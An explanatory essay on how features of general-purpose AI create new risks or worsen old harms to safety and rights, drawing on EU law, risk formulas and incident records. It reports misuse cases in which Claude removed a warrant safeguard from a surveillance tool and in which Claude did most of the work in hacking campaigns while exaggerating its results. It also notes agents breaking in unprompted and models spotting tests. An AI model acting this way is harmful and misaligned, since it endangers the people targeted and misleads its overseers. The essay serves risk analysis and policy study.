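# How the properties of general-purpose AI create new risks and worsen existing harms to safety and rights

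## What general-purpose AI is, and why its properties are treated as a source of risk

General-purpose AI is artificial intelligence that can do many different kinds of task in many different settings. Examples include chatbots, image generators, and software agents that write code or fill in web forms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) use this definition in the second *International AI Safety Report* and estimate that at least 700 million people a week were using the leading systems in early 2026. Most earlier AI products did one job, such as filtering spam or scoring loan applicants, so anyone assessing their risks could start from that job. Regulators and researchers often describe the risks of general-purpose AI in terms of its properties, partly because it has no single job. Properties here are lasting features of the technology, such as opacity, rather than single faults that an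 engineer can find and fix.

### From training to product

Developers begin by training a neural network on a very large, broad collection of text, images or other data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, and the trained network is called the model. A language model is trained to predict the next fragment of a text. After each prediction, an automatic procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right fragment a little more likely next time. With enough repetition, the network learns to reproduce grammar, facts, programming languages and much else that nobody entered by hand.

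A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on smaller sets of examples. Fine-tuning is one form of post-training, which also includes letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. Bengio and colleagues found that gains in ability come increasingly from post-training. A test at the end of broad training can therefore miss much of what the finished product can do.

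The product is the system, which combines the model with an interface, tools such as web search, safeguards, and usually a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user types anything). One model can be used in thousands of systems.

Several organisations usually stand between the training of a model and the people it affects. Suppose one company trains a language model and sells access to it, a second company builds a homework tutor on top, and a school buys the tutor for its pupils. The first company is the provider of a model and the second is the provider of a system, because each develops its product and puts it on the market. The school is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. If the tutor gives a child harmful advice, the cause may lie in the training data, the fine-tuning, the system prompt or the school's decision to leave children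 alone with it, and the school can see only the last of these clearly.

### Safety and fundamental rights

Risks to safety concern injury, death and damage to property. Risks to fundamental rights concern legally protected interests such as privacy, equal treatment, dignity, free expression and an effective remedy. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), published alongside its proposal for the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, gives examples of both. One safety example is an industrial robot with an AI system designed to maximise the work rate in a workshop, which could hurt someone in a situation its designers had not foreseen. One rights example is a score that predicts whether an offender will reoffend. The score is based on data about other people, and the offender may lose the right to be assessed on individual merits.

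Some harms affect both safety and rights. A medical imaging device that learned mostly from one part of the population may misdiagnose patients from the rest, which both injures them and treats them unequally. The Commission listed that case under safety. The distinction still matters because different laws apply and because harms to rights can be harder to notice. A crushed hand is obvious, but an applicant rejected because of a biased score may never suspect it. In 2021, EU product-safety law covered software built into a machine but, except for medical software, left out most stand-alone software, including chatbots.

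### The Commission's five characteristics

The European Commission argued that AI needs its own rules, even though laws on safety, discrimination and data protection already existed, because five characteristics make AI systems qualitatively different from earlier technologies.

| Characteristic | Meaning | The Commission's reason for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | People have a limited ability to understand how certain systems work | Breaches of the law become hard to monitor, identify and prove |
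| Complexity | A system has many linked components and processes | The links add to the difficulty of identifying and proving a breach |
| Continuous adaptation and unpredictability | Some systems go on learning while in use | Behaviour can change in unforeseen ways, with new risks that existing law does not adequately address |
| Autonomous behaviour | Some systems produce outputs such as decisions with little or no human intervention | A system that performs a task without direct human involvement can affect safety |
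| Dependence on data | Results depend on the data and their quality | Correlations in the data can reinforce bias and error, and so worsen discrimination |

The Commission concluded that these characteristics may create new risks to safety and rights, may make existing risks more likely or more intense, and make it hard for authorities to check compliance and enforce the rules.

The five properties do not contribute equally to the three effects. The reasons given for opacity and complexity are almost the same and concern enforcement, since both properties make a breach hard to prove without necessarily causing one. Dependence on data mostly worsens discrimination, which existed long before computers. Continuous adaptation is the clearest candidate for a new risk, because safety checks before sale were designed for products that stay the same afterwards. The reason given for autonomy nearly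 repeats its definition. Presumably the risk is that no person is on hand to notice a mistake and stop it.

The Commission drew on court cases, published research and a public consultation in which 83% of respondents rated the danger to safety as important or very important. That figure measures concern, and the Commission conceded that the risks to rights remained difficult to quantify. Its case is best read as a causal argument supported by examples, not as an estimate of how much harm AI adds to what would have happened anyway.

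The Commission also acknowledged that AI can promote rights, such as those to education and health care, and can reduce harm by correcting the biases, delays and errors of human decision-makers. It said that when AI infringes someone's rights, this is "not a flaw of the technology per se", and it placed responsibility on the humans who design and use AI.

The second caveat is in slight tension with a theory in which characteristics of the technology are the key cause of risk. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) put more emphasis on use in the study that the Commission had ordered, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*. They concluded that specific risks depend on how people use AI and on the design and governance around that use. Domino and Weedon (2026), in *Who Is AI Risk For?*, object to treating risk as an objective property of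 models. They argue that people choose which risks to name and measure, and that a technical framing favours technical fixes over questions of rights, accountability and remedy.

These critics are surely right about individual cases. Opacity in a music recommender hurts hardly anyone, but in a benefits office it can leave a family without income or explanation. Still, a property can make a certain harm more likely across many different uses, and the Commission's argument depends only on that.

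### What the 2021 list left out

The European Commission finished its analysis in April 2021, about nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to a footnote in the analysis, most AI systems then in use were still rule-based, meaning they followed instructions written by programmers. The Commission quoted the OECD's definition of AI, which covered systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" but did not mention essays, pictures or computer code. In a 2020 survey of 9,640 European companies, 13% used AI to optimise processes or equipment and 7% used it for creative and experimental work.

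The five characteristics therefore fit systems that judge people or steer machines better than systems that write. The Commission called AI a general-purpose technology, but it meant a family of programming techniques with many uses, and it said little about a single model with many uses. Its list also left out the low cost of generated content, the dependence of many products on the same few models, fluent false statements, and the ease with which others can copy and alter a released model. The Commission mentioned chatbots in passing, as something an attacker could corrupt by tampering with the training data. It saw a threat to dignity when people mistake a machine they are talking to for a human being, but it did not include human-like conversation among the characteristics.

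The Commission's idea of continuous adaptation was a system that learns as it operates. But the model behind a chatbot usually stays fixed until the provider replaces it, so the changes users notice tend to come from the provider's updates.

### Systemic risk and the Code of Practice

Before adopting the AI Act in 2024, EU lawmakers added duties for providers of general-purpose models, with stricter ones for models that pose systemic risk. Under the Act, a systemic risk is one specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value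 chain, the series of products and services built on a model. A model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to meet these duties. In it, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues list 37 possible sources of systemic risk under three headings.

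Capabilities are what a model can do. The 14 capabilities listed include finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, helping people acquire weapons, persuading and deceiving, planning far ahead, and using tools.

Propensities are what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. The drafters include hallucination (presenting false statements as fact), discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, resistance to goal changes, and "lawlessness", by which they mean acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties a person in the same position would have.

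Affordances and context cover what a model's setting makes possible, including its access to tools or critical infrastructure, how many users it has, how its provider releases it, how much human oversight it has, and how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

The sorting is useful because a single danger often depends on all three. A model that can break into computers does little damage if it tends to respect limits and has no connection to a network. If either the propensity or the connection changes, the same capability becomes serious. The drafters therefore ask providers to consider every version of a model that contributes to the risk, including those with few or no safeguards.

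The Code treats several properties differently from the Commission's 2021 list. Opacity is now one of thirteen contextual factors. Autonomy appears twice, as something a model can do and as a degree of oversight that people choose. The Code no longer lists dependence on data separately and covers it mainly through one of its results, discriminatory bias. It also includes much of what the 2021 list lacked: persuasion, hallucination, reach, release, and the removal of safeguards.

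Samwald and colleagues also name six features that contribute to making a risk systemic:

- It grows with a model's capabilities, or first appears at the frontier.
- It grows with the model's reach.
- It can materialise quickly, perhaps faster than anyone can respond.
- It can set off other systemic risks or a chain reaction.
- Its effects are difficult or impossible to reverse.
- A few people or events can cause harm out of all proportion to their number.

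All but the first of these describe how far and how fast a harm spreads once something has gone wrong. They include little about how the harm starts, which the 37 sources cover.

In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that deals with systemic risk, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote that they had drafted the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. They also warned that the computing threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. Providers must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Discrimination and privacy appear only among the examples for providers to consider when looking for further risks.

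Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the Act's definition is too narrow. They see no clear reason why large-scale discrimination or hallucination should count as systemic only when it comes from the most advanced models, and they point out that a small system embedded in critical infrastructure could escape notice. In finance, where the idea of systemic risk has its longest history, scholars look mainly at how institutions interact. The objection is strong for harms to rights, which a mediocre model can cause if it is widely used, but weaker for help with weapons, where the most capable models plausibly matter most.

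### Likelihood and extent

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, links properties of AI to both. It finds that harm is more likely because AI is opaque and people often don't know it is affecting them. It also finds that the scale and speed of AI use increase the extent of harm, which may reach huge numbers of people very quickly.

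The Joint Committee on Human Rights took more than 70 written submissions and held ten oral evidence sessions before issuing its news release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), so its conclusion is a considered judgement based on testimony, not measurement. Some of its cases, such as facial recognition in public places and the profiling of prisoners, do not need general-purpose AI, though sexualised deepfakes of women and girls come closer to needing it. Like the Commission, the committee also saw benefits, and its chair, Alex Sobel, acknowledged that AI could improve the protection of human rights. The committee complained that UK law applies mainly when AI is deployed and leaves responsibility with users.

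Taken together, these accounts point to nine properties of general-purpose AI:

- Generality lets one model serve uses that its provider never listed, and so never tested.
- Output is cheap and fast, which puts very large audiences within reach of a single product or a single wrongdoer.
- When many services share a model, one error can strike all of them at the same time.
- Because models depend on data, they can reproduce its biases, give away personal information in it, and suffer from tampering with it.
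- Unreliability shows itself in confident false statements and in behaviour that changes from one version or occasion to the next.
- Opacity keeps victims, authorities and often developers from seeing how an output came about, or that AI had any part in it.
- Human-like conversation can persuade people, and some come to rely on it emotionally.
- Autonomy allows a system to take many steps before any person looks at the result.
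- Anyone can copy and adapt an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download, and the provider cannot call the copies back.

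## How to tell a new risk from an old harm made worse

People committed fraud, faked photographs and discriminated against job applicants long before language models existed. Most of the harms now attributed to AI also predate it, so the nine properties matter for the harm they add. This added harm, which researchers also call marginal risk, is the harm that occurs with AI minus the harm that would have occurred without it.

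### A formula for added harm

The following formula is only a bookkeeping device, and no law or standard prescribes it. It separates the different ways in which a technology can make matters worse:

H = N × p × s × (1 − r)

H is the total harm over some period. N is the number of occasions on which harm could occur, p is the chance that one occasion leads to harm, and s is the average severity when it does. The last term, r, is the share of the harm that someone prevents or repairs.

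The harm AI adds is the harm that occurs with AI minus the harm that would occur without it. The risk is new if the harm without AI would be close to zero, whereas AI amplifies an old harm if that amount would already be substantial. The difference can also be negative, when an AI system replaces people who made more mistakes.

Take a fraud in which criminals send messages asking for money. All the numbers here are invented.

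| | Without AI | With AI | Harm multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 |
| Loss per success (s) | €1,000 | €1,000 | 1 |
| Share recovered (r) | 20% | 10% | 1.125 |
| Total harm (H) | €8,000 | €180,000 | 22.5 |

Recovery contributes a factor of 1.125 because victims used to bear 80% of the losses and now bear 90%. The total rises 22.5-fold (10 × 2 × 1.125). Since the fraud already cost €8,000, this is an amplified harm, not a new risk.

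Because the factors multiply, nobody can divide the increase neatly among them. More attempts alone would have added €72,000, a better success rate alone €8,000, and poorer recovery alone €1,000. These add up to €81,000, less than half of the actual increase of €172,000. The rest comes from the changes happening together. The multiplication also helps defenders. If mail providers could push the attempts back down to 10,000, losses would fall to €18,000 even with the other two changes in place.

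Cheap, fast output mainly raises N. Generality also raises N, because a model with more uses can go wrong on more occasions. Human-like conversation can raise p by making a lie more convincing, while unreliability and biased data raise it without anyone intending harm. Autonomy can raise s, since an agent may build on a mistake for hours before anyone checks its work. Autonomy also lowers r. So do opacity, which keeps victims from complaining, and open release, which keeps a provider from recalling a faulty model.

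Shared models are harder to classify because the formula uses averages. Suppose that 1,000 clinics each have a 1% chance per year of a serious software fault. On average, ten clinics fail per year, whether their faults are independent or they all share one model and fail together. If the faults are independent, about ten clinics fail each year and their neighbours take the patients. Sharing one model is far worse, because all 1,000 clinics fail at once, about once a century on average, and the patients have nowhere to go. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) therefore tells developers to check whether correlated failures across high-stakes fields could turn a fault into a catastrophe.

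The formula also requires a common unit, which many harms to rights lack. For example, a wrongful arrest and a leak of medical records can't be measured on the same scale. Analysts also have to estimate what the world would be like without AI, because they can't observe it.

### The six-step test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a procedure for that estimate, which they adapted from computer security. They wrote it for the deliberate misuse of open-weight models, not for accidents. An analyst should:

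1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical and legal.
4. Show evidence that the models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could adapt, perhaps by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

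The second and third steps establish H without AI, and the fourth estimates how far AI raises it. Experiments help most at the fourth step. For example, researchers give one group a chatbot and another only a search engine, then compare the groups' progress on a dangerous biology task. The fifth step is easy to forget, but it matters because a harm may rise sharply when a tool appears and fall again once banks or platforms respond.

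Kapoor and colleagues examined two cases. The first was fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made these possible, and an earlier bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 of them. The researchers concluded that open-weight image models still added considerable risk, with no easy defence. Users could fine-tune the models to depict a particular person, people without technical skill could then use the fine-tuned versions, and many of the models ran on an ordinary laptop or phone. Platforms can take the images down, but nobody can withdraw the models once they have been released.

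The second case was the automated search for weaknesses in software. Attackers already had tools for this, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that any attacker had succeeded with an open-weight model. Defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and colleagues therefore judged the added risk to be low, assuming that defenders would keep the better tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That was reasonable in February 2024, but models have since become much better at finding software flaws, so anyone relying on the judgement today should run the test again.

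Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to seven earlier studies, one for each common type of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. They noted that this did not make the studies wrong, but meant that the studies could not, on their own, show that open-weight models had increased the risk. The gaps also did not show that the risk was low, which people can easily overlook when they cite the result.

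The procedure can be applied beyond open-weight models. *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) applies it to web search, where an AI search tool should be compared with an ordinary search engine, not with a world without search. But the six steps set no threshold for how much added risk is too much. They also leave out the benefits of releasing a model and dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

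How much risk a model appears to add can depend on the baseline. An open-weight model may add a lot of risk compared with no AI, but little compared with a closed model whose safeguards are easy to defeat. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a growing risk. If each new model adds 10% to the risk left by the last one, every release looks tolerable, yet after ten releases the risk has grown about 2.6-fold. Measuring each model against the level of risk at a fixed date avoids this problem.

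### Risks that are unique to AI and risks that it exacerbates

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology makes a similar distinction in the generative AI profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024). The profile lists twelve risks "unique to or exacerbated by" generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. It covers only risks with some existing evidence and leaves out speculation about future systems.

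NIST's wording gives a fair indication of which of its twelve risks are new and which are old harms made worse, though NIST does not sort them this way itself. It defines six in terms of "eased" access or production or "lowered" barriers: weapons information, violent or hateful content, disinformation, cyberattacks, copying of protected works, and abusive imagery. It describes a seventh, harmful bias, partly as the amplification of historical biases. So at least seven look mainly like old harms made worse.

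The best candidates for new risks are confabulation, which is NIST's word for hallucination, and emotional entanglement with an AI system, but even these are not clear-cut. In one of NIST's examples of confabulation, a false summary of a patient's records leads a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. Doctors misdiagnosed patients long before AI, so only the cause is new in this case.

Whether a risk counts as new depends partly on how narrowly one describes it. Kapoor and colleagues call AI-made sexual images of specific people a new risk, although they record that people had been making such pictures with Photoshop for years. The harm is old if described as sexual humiliation by faked picture, but close to new if described as a convincing fake that a classmate can make in minutes. The narrower description is often more useful because defences target particular ways of causing harm. A law against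 the pictures may already exist but fail if the police cannot handle the number of cases.

NIST raises a further difficulty, which arises when AI serves some groups better than others. Suppose a chatbot gives good legal advice in English and mediocre advice in Romanian. Romanian speakers do worse than English speakers, but perhaps better than they did with no advice at all. By the formula, AI would then have done them no harm. Many people would still call the gap unfair, and it may be unlawful. NIST deals with this by choosing examples of bias in which someone ended up worse off than without any AI system. Those examples are hard to dispute, but they leave out the contested cases.

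### Rating rights one at a time

Lawyers usually ask whether someone has breached a right, not how much total harm resulted. A fundamental rights impact assessment combines that question with the engineer's question of how likely and how severe a harm is. The EU AI Act requires certain deployers of high-risk systems to carry out this assessment before first use. According to the European Commission's notice of 16 November 2026, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the duty applies from 2 December 2027. Comments on the draft questionnaire are open until 15 January 2027.

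*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) sets out a fuller method for researchers who apply for EU funding. Mantelero prepared the note for the Commission's research directorate, and it carries a disclaimer that it is not official EU guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), assessors take each affected right separately and ask how likely harm is, how many people are exposed, how serious the harm would be, and how much effort it would take to undo. They then rate the risk to that right as low, medium, high or very high.

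The four questions form two pairs. An earlier article, *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024), combines probability with exposure to get likelihood, and gravity with the effort of reversal to get severity. Likelihood and severity together give the rating for each right. All the ratings are in words, and there is no overall score.

Suppose a bank's credit-scoring tool poses a low risk to property, a medium risk to privacy and a very high risk of discrimination. Averaging these ratings would give roughly medium and hide the risk of discrimination, which should stop the launch. It would also imply that the bank could make up for discriminating by protecting its customers' data especially well, which no court would accept. The four levels only rank risks from low to very high. Nobody knows whether the step from low to medium is as large as the step from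 high to very high, so arithmetic on them means little.

*Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, by Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, gives each right a numerical score based on severity and probability, so that different deployers can repeat the exercise. The paper tests the method on LoanLens, a credit-scoring system that uses generative AI. In the matrix published by MediaLaws (2025), human dignity has an intensity of 10 and a remediation effort of 2, which average to a severity of 6. With the likelihood set at 1, the final score is 6%. The score for the rights of the elderly is 4.5%.

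Numbers like these make it easier to compare a system before and after a change. But by these numbers, dignity would be a third more at risk than the rights of the elderly, and it is hard to see what observation could confirm that. Rating risk in words, as Mantelero does, seems more honest, though two assessors can disagree about whether a risk is "high" just as they can about whether it is 6%.

Getting people to consider the full range of rights may be the harder problem. Many organisations already carry out data protection assessments, which by law should cover more than privacy, but according to the May 2026 note they rarely do. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights similarly found that most AI providers knew about the risks to privacy and equal treatment, but providers of tools that assess children's reading often failed to consider the right to education.

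None of the four questions involves comparing the system with the clerk it replaces, so a rights assessment rates the total risk of using the system, not the harm it adds. This is defensible because a rejected applicant has the same claim whether the discrimination came from a person or a model. But even a large number of assessments that found high risk would not show that AI had made anything worse.

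### What incident counts measure

People who want to know whether harm from AI is rising often turn to three public collections, which count quite different things.

The AI Incident Database collects reports, mostly from the news, of AI systems causing or nearly causing harm. Its numbering had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news articles and also counts hazards, meaning events that could lead to harm. It listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards around September 2026, nearly eleven times as many. One entry at the time was a warning from China's minister of state security about AI-driven threats, rather than a case of someone being harmed.

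The MIT AI Risk Repository catalogues risks that researchers have described in published work, so its total grows as they describe more risks, whether or not any harm has occurred. MIT also runs an incident tracker. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) explains that the tracker uses language models to classify entries from the AI Incident Database. A trend that appears in both the tracker and the database is therefore not independently confirmed, because both rely on the same entries.

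Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024. More recent figures show how much the editors' work affects the count. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reported 108 new entries for the three months to January 2026. The next batch had 109, and Atherton had spent part of that period searching Balkan news for older cases that the database had missed. The batch after that had 148, a rise of 36%, and Atherton noted a concentrated group of reports from Kosovo, which is not evidence that AI suddenly became dangerous there.

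Suppose that AI causes 1,000 harmful events every year. If journalists and editors record 10% of them one year and 15% the next, reports rise by 50% while harm stays the same. Reports can also understate a real increase in harm. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* cautions that relying on the media probably undercounts incidents, that the figures for past years keep changing, and that there is no agreed standard for a "serious" incident. Harms that victims cannot see, such as a biased rejection, are especially unlikely to reach a newspaper.

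Use of AI is also growing, so incidents may rise even as incidents per user fall. The OECD notes that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news, but this is better evidence about news coverage than about safety. The databases provide good evidence that a type of harm happens and of how it happens, but not of how often. They provide almost no evidence of what would have happened without AI.

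### The argument that AI is normal technology

With so little measurement, judgments about whether a risk is new depend much on what one expects from institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor, who also worked on the six-step test, make the best-known case for calm in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control, rather than something like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not imply that AI is unimportant.

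*AI as Normal Technology* bases its case on the different paces of inventing a method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to adopt it. It argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind what the technology can do, because institutions and regulators slow it down. Before a hospital can use a model that has passed a medical exam to treat patients, it has to test the model, train staff, arrange insurance and satisfy a regulator, and someone may find faults at each stage. In the formula, slow adoption keeps N small while institutions learn to lower p and raise r.

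The argument from slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals and power stations, but much less so for harms that need no institution's permission, such as fraud or a teenager making a fake nude of a classmate. A legal scholar makes the related point in a Jotwell review that the argument does not extend to laws on existing harms, such as deepfakes and misinformation. That is probably the strongest reply for the harms to safety and rights discussed here, because it accepts the claim about slow adoption and shows how much falls outside it.

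In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens raises a broader objection. The essay grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but argues that a gradual start does not imply that AI is continuous with past technologies, since a very abrupt middle could still follow. This is logically correct, but it gives no positive reason to expect the abrupt middle.

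By May 2026, *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) was treating whether AI is a normal technology as the fundamental question, and it is still unsettled. Models have become far more capable, but the thesis that AI is a normal technology is about adoption, so capability alone cannot refute it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, a companion to their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor warned readers not to change their minds because one product, GPT-5, had disappointed them. The same caution applies to one impressive product, but less so to a long run of them, since better models also give hospitals and banks more reason to adopt AI quickly.

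Consumers have adopted AI quickly. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading systems every week, and most of them needed nobody's approval to start. Safeguards have been slower to arrive. Under the dates that the EU revised in 2026, as Rijo reports, banks and insurers that use AI to assess credit or set certain premiums need not begin their rights assessments until December 2027, more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed the AI Act.

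## Generality: one model with many uses nobody listed in advance

Developers of a general-purpose model train it first and then find out what it can do, whereas the makers of an insulin pump decide its purpose before designing it. Users keep finding new uses for the model long after its release.

Broad training gives a model skills that nobody specified, because predicting computer code or text about chemistry or case law well takes something close to competence in those fields. The same skill can serve helpful and harmful ends, which researchers call dual use. A model that translates Arabic for a refugee charity can also translate for someone recruiting informers among the refugees. Users choose the purpose after release, usually by typing a sentence, and the provider learns of it late, if at all.

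Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a wide range of misuse of the company's Claude models. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic banned people who had used Claude for fake dating apps, files on dissidents and rocket-guidance software. A group in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and went back to Claude within hours to find out why it had failed. A user in Mali, probably a consultant to the state intelligence service, built a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. At the user's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes a dossier on any phone number. Banning the account did not affect the finished platform, which runs on local computers.

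Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common misuse is. Much of the work was ordinary, such as database design and report writing, which paying customers ask for every day.

### Assessing a product by its intended purpose

Product safety law usually starts from a product's intended purpose. The EU AI Act defines this as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The intended purpose largely determines whether a system counts as high-risk, and so which duties apply. Providers of high-risk systems must also consider reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

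From the stated purpose of a system that ranks job applicants, an assessor can work out who applies, which errors matter and how a hurried recruiter might rely too much on the ranking. "Answering questions and helping with tasks" accurately describes a chatbot's purpose, but an assessor can learn almost nothing from it about what to test. Considering foreseeable misuse doesn't help much either, because assessors can foresee almost any misuse of a chatbot in general terms but very little of it in the detail that a test requires.

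Providers can also narrow a model's stated purpose. EU law treats software as a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. A chatbot whose provider disclaims medical advice will generally stay outside those rules, even if many people ask it about chest pain. A company that turns a general chatbot into a high-risk product takes on a provider's duties under the AI Act, but a person asking a question at home doesn't change anyone's legal duties. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models partly fill this gap because they apply whatever the model's purpose.

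### What tests leave out

Testers may be able to sample a model's uses even if the law cannot list them. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three ways of testing for dangerous abilities: automated assessments, experts who play the attacker, and trials that compare people who have the model with people who don't. Automated tests are repeatable and broad, but they poorly imitate the back-and-forth through which a real person misuses a model. Trials with people capture more of that exchange, though each one tests only a narrow question.

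Even a large random sample of conversations can miss many serious failures. Suppose a provider checks 10,000 conversations drawn at random from real use and finds no serious failure. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. If 700 million people each have one conversation a week, that rate would mean about 210,000 serious failures every week. Providers also cannot draw such a sample before release, because the uses do not exist yet.

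Testers may also be examining a different system from the one people will use. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, points out that software that lets a model plan and use other tools can make it more capable than the model alone, and can lead it to give help it would otherwise have withheld. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

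### Cyberattacks

Programmers spend much of their time finding out why code doesn't work. They read it, guess where an assumption fails, and test the guess. People who look for security flaws do much the same with other people's software. Security firms have the owner's permission and criminals don't, but the code doesn't show whether permission was given, so a model has to rely mostly on what the user tells it.

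Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes operators who took advantage of this generality. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored, using its programming agent Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The operators claimed to work for security firms testing defences, and they divided the campaign into tasks that each looked legitimate.

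Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step. A handful of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its results, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators, like other users, had to spend time checking its output.

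Outsiders could do little to check this account. Independent researchers disputed it because Anthropic had published no technical traces that others could look for in their own networks, according to Check Point Research (2026), part of a security company.

The evidence for a break-in at Mexican government agencies a few months later is firmer, because investigators recovered the attacker's records. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports findings by Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up, that nine agencies were breached between December 2025 and February 2026 and that Claude generated and executed about 75% of the remote activity. The stolen data included 195 million identities and tax records, which exceeds Mexico's population, so the figure presumably includes companies, duplicates or dead people. However, Claims Journal's *Hacker Used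 Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) notes that Mexico's electoral institute had found no breach, that the state of Jalisco denied one, and that Gambit released its research alongside news of $61 million in funding.

A smaller case from October 2026 is probably more telling. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, had found the hacker's control software exposed on the internet and watched the agents at work. Reuters independently reviewed the activity and identified the victims.

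The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. In about three weeks, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and succeeded at roughly one in twelve. A successful break-in typically took around 23 hours, and Fagerland estimated that the AI cost about $5,000 in total, or $50 per break-in. At the agents' pace, a person would have needed about 2,300 hours for the successful break-ins alone, which is more than a year of full-time work.

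None of the hacker's tools appear to have been built for crime. The hacker apparently used a mixture of Claude Code and the Chinese model DeepSeek, run on an open-source platform whose creator said it "was not designed for hacking attacks". An assessment of the models or the platform against their intended purposes would have found nothing wrong.

Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took. Deere saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said its affected site held only product support information. The case is good evidence that hacking attempts have become cheap and require little skill, but much weaker evidence about the losses they cause.

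Other records support this. Anthropic traced a campaign against roughly fifty organisations to a group that included two undergraduates. It also analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse and found that technical skill no longer separates the most dangerous users from the rest. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 80 published cases for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. Those totals depend on what people notice and report. The share of cases in which AI reportedly did some of the attack work itself also rose, from 16% to 45%, which is harder to explain by press attention alone.

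Hacking is an old harm, and in these cases a person still decided to attack. Generality has mainly changed who can attack and how many targets one person can manage at once. Agents have also broken into systems without anyone telling them to, which is a problem of autonomy.

### Biology

Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models would provide such help, either. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew whether a beginner could use such answers to succeed in the laboratory.

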